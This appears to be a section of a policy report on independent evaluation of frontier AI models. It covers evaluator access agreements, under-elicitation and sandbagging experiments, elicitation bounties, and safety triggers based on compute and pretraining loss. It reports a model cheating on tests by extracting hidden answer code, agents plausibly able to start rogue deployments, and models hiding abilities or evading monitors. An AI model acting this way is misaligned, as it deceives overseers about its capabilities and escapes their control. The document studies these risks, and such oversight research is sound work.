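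METR did not publish the checklist in full. In an online discussion, METR's Sato listed it among the redactions, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Without the full checklist, however, outsiders couldn't judge how probing its questions were.

OpenAI's contracts required testers to get its written approval before publishing and to keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential, according to extracts it released in November 2025. OpenAI gave some biology and cybersecurity testers model versions without safeguards. It doesn't normally release those versions, so under the contract wording, the results that matter most for a capability threshold could stay confidential even after the safeguarded model launches. OpenAI offered all its testers payment or free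 use of its models, and said that no payment depended on the results.

### Four companies' internal models

METR got better terms for a pilot in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly could start one on a small scale, but could not make it highly robust.

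The testers read documents and also ran the models. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. When progress was easy to check, the agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement or stealth.

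None of the four companies could veto the public report. They could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and they saw a draft a week before publication, but their approval wasn't required. Each could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company began the exercise and left. If ten companies started and the two with alarming results withdrew, the public would see eight fairly reassuring assessments and wouldn't know that the other two had taken part.

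METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced both the silent exit option and which redactions it contested. A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. That standard is reasonable, but METR might have applied it differently to a company whose cooperation it didn't need.

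### A score that depended on how METR counted cheating

In June 2026, METR returned to the older kind of agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning traces and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding scaffold. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions (METR, 2026). But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

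METR couldn't get a reliable score either. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
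| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR had no safeguards to pay for, but it still faced a choice that changed the result more than twentyfold. It didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement based on the general trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A developer's own elicitation can therefore influence an outsider's conclusion even when the outsider has run the model.

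### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic started first. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it.

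Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. They have company equipment, office space and internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights.

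METR did not test the unreleased models in its November study of Anthropic's research speed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For the accompanying review of Anthropic's August report, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers of the review can therefore tell when important evidence is missing, but they can't assess that evidence themselves.

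### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assessors have different tasks and some have further restrictions:

| Assessor | Task | Access to models | Further limits or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
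| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | OpenAI must confirm facts learned only from employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Checkpoints from that run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within the run |
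| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal | No published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Models' internals, through its own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research and Transluce negotiated the right to describe the restrictions OpenAI places on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. It will also give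 its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms make refusals visible, so OpenAI faces some consequences for hiding evidence.

Publication delays are harder to judge. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before findings were published. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak, which criminals could use immediately. But if the finding is that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a delay could let the company launch the model before the public learns of the finding.

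OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce said its pilot was not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to staff it hadn't already approved, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

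Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of their pilot. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) had described six people working for four months on training, evaluations and internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale researchers feared Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Outsiders can't tell whose reading is right without the text of the agreement, but the dispute shows how a company can restrict an assessment without vetoing any of its text.

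For under-elicitation, what the assessors examine matters more than the access they have. OpenAI focused this first phase on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether a score below a biology or hacking threshold understates what the model can do. Their work could help indirectly, for example if Apollo caught a model underperforming on purpose, but it mostly doesn't address weak capability testing by the developer.

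### Recovering ability that a model doesn't show

Outside testers who run a model may still miss abilities it doesn't display. Researchers have studied this by deliberately hiding an ability, so they know what a successful tester should find.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. When they tried to recover the full performance without the password, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. Training on one kind of task could also unlock abilities in other areas, even abilities locked with a different password.

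Those demonstrations have to come from someone who can already do the task, so testers may have no good ones for tasks that no human can do, which are the most worrying cases. When the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning still often recovered the ability, though less reliably.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs). The team also built a tougher lock, which disrupted the model's internal processing whenever the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability from models with either lock, while steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what the tougher lock had hidden. A tester who could only write prompts would have recovered the multiple-choice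 ability with some effort, but would have badly underestimated how well the model with the tougher lock could program.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones. Prompting was again unreliable. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance. But it sometimes raised the other models' scores too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

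For a capability threshold, it often doesn't matter whether the model was hiding an ability or learned it on the spot. If one example and a little training are enough to produce a dangerous ability, an attacker with the weights can produce it either way. The distinction matters more for a model that stays on the company's servers and that customers can't fine-tune.

In all three experiments, researchers had deliberately trained the models to hide something, and the models were usually smaller than the leading commercial ones. A model that learned during ordinary training to hide its abilities might be more resistant to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also can't make up for a missing debugger or web browser. Still, the results strongly support letting outside testers fine-tune models, which was not on the list of what OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol.

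### Whether outsiders test well enough

Developers know their models better than outside testers do and often have better scaffolds. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI warns that a standard scaffold can understate a model's ability. It cites GPT-5.5, whose results on simulated networks changed materially with the scaffold. An outside tester with a poor scaffold could therefore give a company a finding that its model lacks a dangerous capability, which would look independent but be less reliable than the company's own.

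Outside testers can help even if they are weaker than the company's own team, as long as the higher valid score counts. Suppose the company's team has a 50% chance of drawing out a dangerous ability and the outside team has a 40% chance. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70% (1 − 0.5 × 0.6). If the company acts only when both succeed, the chance that it acts is 20%. Giving outsiders the company's scaffold improves their testing but also passes on the scaffold's faults, so they should try their own as well.

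Lack of time is harder to fix. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and tests before a launch have to fit the company's schedule. METR prefers to assess a whole company periodically, including its internal models, independently of releases. That removes the launch deadline, but the company may then release a model between assessments.

Critics worry most that outside testers depend on developers' goodwill. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. That removes one of the pressures on the Gujarat auditors but leaves another, since a company can stop inviting an assessor it finds too critical. For Transluce's work at OpenAI, the company also approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Outsiders have more freedom to test models whose weights anyone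 can download, and METR has evaluated several from DeepSeek without the company's involvement.

Readers need to know these conditions, but outside testers haven't always reported them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed that every evaluation report should cover who the auditors are, what they tested, how, with what access, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 from 0 to 2 on each of these topics. The average was 1.25 for what the testers examined but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. All seven reports from METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero on selection and payment. The scores measure how fully a report describes the conditions of the testing, not how good the testing was.

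Cotra (2026) of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so outside assessors should produce new evidence instead of mainly checking those claims. Cotra also wants assessors to publish much more of their evidence, which would let other scientists judge the assessors and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that protecting trade secrets rules out full disclosure.

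Every outsider with access to an unreleased model is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used up substantial credit, though the key worked only for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A company can reduce this risk by having outsiders work on its own premises and computers, as OpenAI does with Transluce. But the company then controls the tools and could see what the assessors are looking for.

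### Government testers

A government can make access compulsory, as the EU has done, so that testers don't have to rely on developers' goodwill. In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, proposed requiring developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. By contrast, OpenAI describes its work with the British and American testing institutes as collaboration.

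Government testers can also use classified knowledge of weapons that no company or charity should have. But they need skilled staff, and the EU's AI Office has only a small unit for evaluating models. Governments also have their own interests. A government that fears falling behind a rival country may not want to hear that its leading company's model needs a delay, and an intelligence agency may prefer to keep a new hacking ability secret. Compulsory access is most useful if the testers can publish results their own government dislikes.

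### Paying for what testers uncover

A company or regulator could offer a reward to anyone who elicits more capability from a model, instead of giving a few organisations deep access. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Petrov and Volkov tried this by opening two hacking competitions to teams of AI agents. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of one and the top 10% of the other, and the prizes totalled $7,500. They proposed regular "elicitation bounties" as a cheap way to track what models can do.

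OpenAI already pays for some safety findings. Its open red-teaming challenge in 2025 invited examples of sandbagging, among other faults, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI's safety bug bounty requires behaviour in one category to be reproducible at least half the time. A rule like that would be a mistake in an elicitation bounty, because an attack that works on 10% of attempts would earn nothing, even though a patient hacker could keep trying until it worked.

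A better bounty would pay for the gap between the company's score and the highest score that someone else can reproduce on fresh tasks. Fresh tasks matter because people who try hundreds of set-ups will sometimes get a high score by luck. At $10,000 a point, raising a score from 35% to 62% would earn $270,000. A regulator or an independent fund should hold the money, since a company facing $60 million in safeguard costs could pay a single tester far more than the bounty to stay quiet, though paying off a hundred competing teams would be much harder.

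Open bounties work best for models that are already public. A company can't safely give hundreds of strangers an unreleased model that helps with biological weapons and never refuses. It would have to vet a small group of testers and have them work in a secure environment, which again raises the question of who chooses the testers.

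## Triggers that depend less on elicitation

Outside testers may elicit more capability from a model than its developer does, but the safeguards still depend on a test score, and anyone can get a low score by testing badly. Some proposals add a margin in case the score is too low. Others replace the score with something that weak testing can't change, such as the date, the computing power used in training, or how well the model predicts text.

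### The price of a safety buffer

Suppose a company believes that a model becomes dangerous at 60% on a hacking test, and that its elicitation may understate a model's score by up to 15 points. To catch every dangerous model, the company has to set the trigger at 60 − 15 = 45%.

Some safe models will then trigger the safeguards too. Imagine 100 models with true scores spaced evenly from 30% to 80%, so that 40 are dangerous. For each model, testing misses between 0 and 15 points, and every amount is equally likely. On average, three possible triggers would give these results:

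| Trigger | Dangerous models caught, out of 40 | Safe models flagged, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no buffer) | 25 | 0 |
| 52.5% (half the buffer) | 36 | 4 |
| 45% (full buffer) | 40 | 15 |

The full buffer catches 15 dangerous models that would otherwise get through, but it also produces 15 false alarms. If each false alarm costs $60 million, as in the earlier example, the total is $900 million. Half the buffer catches most of those dangerous models for about a quarter of the money. Going from half to full adds three false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught, so it makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. That is probably true for a model that could help start an epidemic.

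The company can also save money honestly by testing better, because better tests allow fewer false alarms. If it can show that its tests understate a model's capability by at most 5 points, it can raise the trigger to 55% and still catch all 40 dangerous models, with 5 false alarms instead of 15. But it could save the same money by claiming without evidence that the understatement is small, so someone else should measure it.

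The buffer also gives the company a new score to stay under. A model with a true score of 62% might get 50% with the company's usual scaffold, which is enough to trigger the safeguards. If the company leaves out a debugger and the score drops to 44%, the safeguards no longer apply. The elicitation gap has grown from 12 points to 18, but the buffer allowed for only 15. That allowance may have been accurate for testers trying to get a high score, but it is too small for testers who would prefer a low one. Lowering the trigger again would only give the company a lower score to stay under. Even when testers try to get a high score, the gap can be too large for any buffer. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score by 69 points, which is more than the whole distance from zero to the danger level in this example.

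### Safeguards unless the developer shows they are unnecessary

With a buffer, a score of 44% counts as reassuring no matter how the company got it. Under a reversed burden of proof, the safeguards apply unless the developer shows that the model doesn't need them. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this in 2025, when they applied safeguards to models because they could not rule out dangerous biological abilities.

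The difference shows up in how much a reassuring result is worth. Suppose that half of all models at some stage of development are dangerous, and that a weak test misses 60% of the dangerous ones but never flags a safe one. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is still

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

A thorough test that misses only 5% of dangerous models brings the chance that the model is dangerous down to 4.8%. If the rule requires a chance below 5%, only the thorough test is enough. A company that tests weakly has to pay for the safeguards anyway, so it no longer saves K in the earlier inequality.

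The company can still influence the result by arguing that its model was unlikely to be dangerous even before testing. If that chance was 5%, a negative result on the weak test lowers it to about 3%, which is low enough to pass. The company can also overstate how sensitive its test is. Experiments with password-locked models can measure sensitivity, but a real model might hide or lack an ability in a different way.

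Someone also has to judge the proof. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic bore the burden of proof and also decided whether it had met it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) treats it as obvious that developers must be able to align and control superintelligent AI before they release it, but does not say whom they would have to convince.

Reversing the burden of proof for every AI model would be prohibitively expensive, since a student's small chatbot would need the same proof as a leading company's next release. The rule therefore needs an inexpensive way to identify the models it covers.

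### Dates and computing power

Weak testing cannot delay a safeguard that takes effect on a fixed date. A regulator could, for example, require every leading company to strengthen its protection of model weights by a certain day, whatever its models score. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period for each model instead. As Faisal (2026) describes it in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, a company that trains an internal model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days after training before using it for AI research. The company would still have some control, because it could dispute when training ended or whether the model advances the frontier. Date-based triggers also don't measure what a model can do, so they come too early if progress is slow and too late if it is fast.

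Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, does not depend on how hard a developer tries to elicit the model's abilities. Regulators can check it against records of chips and electricity, and a company can predict it before training begins. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned laws largely assumed that larger-scale pretraining was the path to more advanced abilities, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. That extra reasoning happens after training, so a count of training operations does not include it.

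California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that many were far below that threshold. A trigger at 10^26 would have missed these models even if nobody at Anthropic had tried to avoid it.

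Better training methods cause this drift. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train now will need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Regulators could keep lowering the trigger, but it would catch more and more harmless models from less efficient developers.

### Pretraining loss

Companies train a language model in two main stages. The first, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text and produces a base model. The second, reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the base model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss means a better model.

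Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word), takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77.

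The test involves no scaffold, no tools and no choice of how many attempts to allow. Reasoning step by step doesn't lower the loss either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A company therefore has almost no way to get a worse result through lazy elicitation.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using the measure in shared safety standards. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token (a geometric average).

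| OpenAI base model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, under which developers would commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This reverses the burden of proof, since developers would have to show that they can monitor a model, whatever dangerous abilities it turns out to have.

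Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range and warns that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects models to get better at recognising tests. Both are good reasons for a trigger that doesn't rely on a list of dangers or on a model's performance in tests it can recognise.

### How soon a limit would bind

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

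Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a company's best base model is at 0.76. At the old rate, the company would reach the limit in 0.06 / 0.022 = 2.7 years. At the new rate, it would take 0.06 / 0.156 = 0.38 years, or less than five months. If the monitoring milestone needs a year of research, the limit would cause no delay at the old rate, but at the new rate it would delay better base models by more than seven months. A safeguard deadline based on the old trend would come more than two years late.

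A seven-month delay makes K large again, and Karnofsky has described how the prospect of a pause affected risk assessment at Anthropic. Staff could keep a strong model from reaching the limit by making its loss look higher than it is, or decide too readily that the milestone had been met. The phrase "a successor to today's monitors" doesn't specify how well the successor must work.

The faster trend may also be partly an artefact. Only a few of the 13 models came after the break in the trend line, and OpenAI concedes that it tested them on a small amount of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

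### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and published the company's own loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss stayed informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in loss came with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

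Loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives his comparison of loss with AECI scores:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss as one another, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. A low loss can therefore be a reason to apply safeguards, but a high loss can't justify leaving them out. Dangerous-capability tests have the same limitation, so a company wouldn't solve the problem by using loss alone for a rule-out.

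His second objection is that a company can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. oaoage mentions changing the training set-up or the format of the evaluation. An obvious way is to change the test text. Suppose a base model has a loss of 0.60 on ordinary code and 1.40 on less predictable material, such as long strings of identification numbers. If the numbers make up 10% of the test, the loss is 0.68, and if they make up 20%, it is 0.76. If the trigger is a loss below 0.70, the model meets it only on the first test. At the 2026 rate, that difference in loss represents about six months of progress. OpenAI measures loss on its own code and Anthropic on its own data, so at present each company chooses its own mix.

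Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,040, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.61. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic much closer to a shared limit. Anthropic therefore had a reason to dislike a crude version of the proposal, but the problem is real. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely solve it.

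A developer could also raise its model's loss by making the model overconfident, without changing any of its preferred answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower loss, because loss also depends on confidence. Suppose one model gives its preferred answer, out of two, a probability of 90% and is right 80% of the time. Its loss is 0.54. Another gives its preferred answer a probability of 75% and is right 78% of the time, so its loss is 0.53. An auditor who has the developer's model can undo the overconfidence by rescaling the probabilities before measuring the loss.

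An auditor could also test every company's models on the same secret text. Leaks would matter less than they do with ordinary benchmarks, because a model that memorised the text would have a lower loss and reach the limit sooner. But the auditor could do little if a company kept useful code out of pretraining and added it later.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be the more dangerous route. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents of misbehaviour. Lorica adds that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. If they did, the first models after the limit lifted might be much stronger than the last ones before it.

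### The counterproposal

Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggested.

These additions cover what loss misses, but some of them depend on elicitation, which loss avoids. A general benchmark score depends on elicitation, although a company that also uses the score to sell its model has less reason to keep it low. Tests of whether a model can evade monitors depend on elicitation even more, and a model might hide this ability deliberately. Measuring the speed of research requires no elicitation, but it requires a lot of judgement. In its October study of Anthropic, METR found that much of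 the evidence it had to keep confidential had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

The effectiveness of these triggers would depend heavily on how companies combined the measures. Suppose a company has an independent 50% chance of keeping each of four measures below its limit by dubious means. It escapes the safeguards only 6% of the time (0.5^4) if crossing any one limit triggers them, but 94% of the time if all four must be crossed. However, triggering safeguards when any one limit is crossed also causes more false alarms. If each measure independently raises a false alarm 10% of the time, at least one of the four will do so 34% of the time.

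In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had earlier proposed publishing how it allocates its computing power. If such figures separated pretraining from reinforcement learning, outsiders could see when a company was moving work to reinforcement learning, which a loss limit doesn't cover.

### Hard to influence, but less informative

| Trigger | How a developer could still influence it | How closely it tracks a specific danger |
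|---|---|---|
| Test score with a buffer | Weaken the test by more than the buffer allows | Closely, if the test is realistic |
| Proof that safeguards are unnecessary | Overstate the test's sensitivity or find a friendly judge | Closely, if the proof is sound |
| Date | Dispute when training ended or which models count | Hardly at all |
| Training compute | Train more efficiently or rely on longer reasoning | Loosely, and less each year |
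| Pretraining loss | Choose the test text and tokens, or shift gains to later training | Loosely, through general ability |

The measures that are hardest for developers to influence tend to be the least informative about any particular harm. If a company removed virology papers from its training data so that its model couldn't help anyone make a weapon, the model's loss on computer code would hardly change, and its training compute might not change at all. A realistic biology test would detect the reduced risk, but the company could also under-elicit the model's capabilities on that test.

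A rule could combine both kinds of measure. A crude one, such as loss or compute, would decide which models need safeguards by default, and a company could avoid them only by showing, through thorough tests of the specific danger, that its model doesn't need them. With the earlier invented figures, thorough testing costs 2 million and the safeguards cost 60 million, so the tests would be worth paying for if the company had more than a 1 in 30 chance of clearing its model. The high cost of safeguards would then reward convincing tests instead of weak ones. But a favourable verdict would be worth 60 million to the company, so it should have no say in who judges the results.
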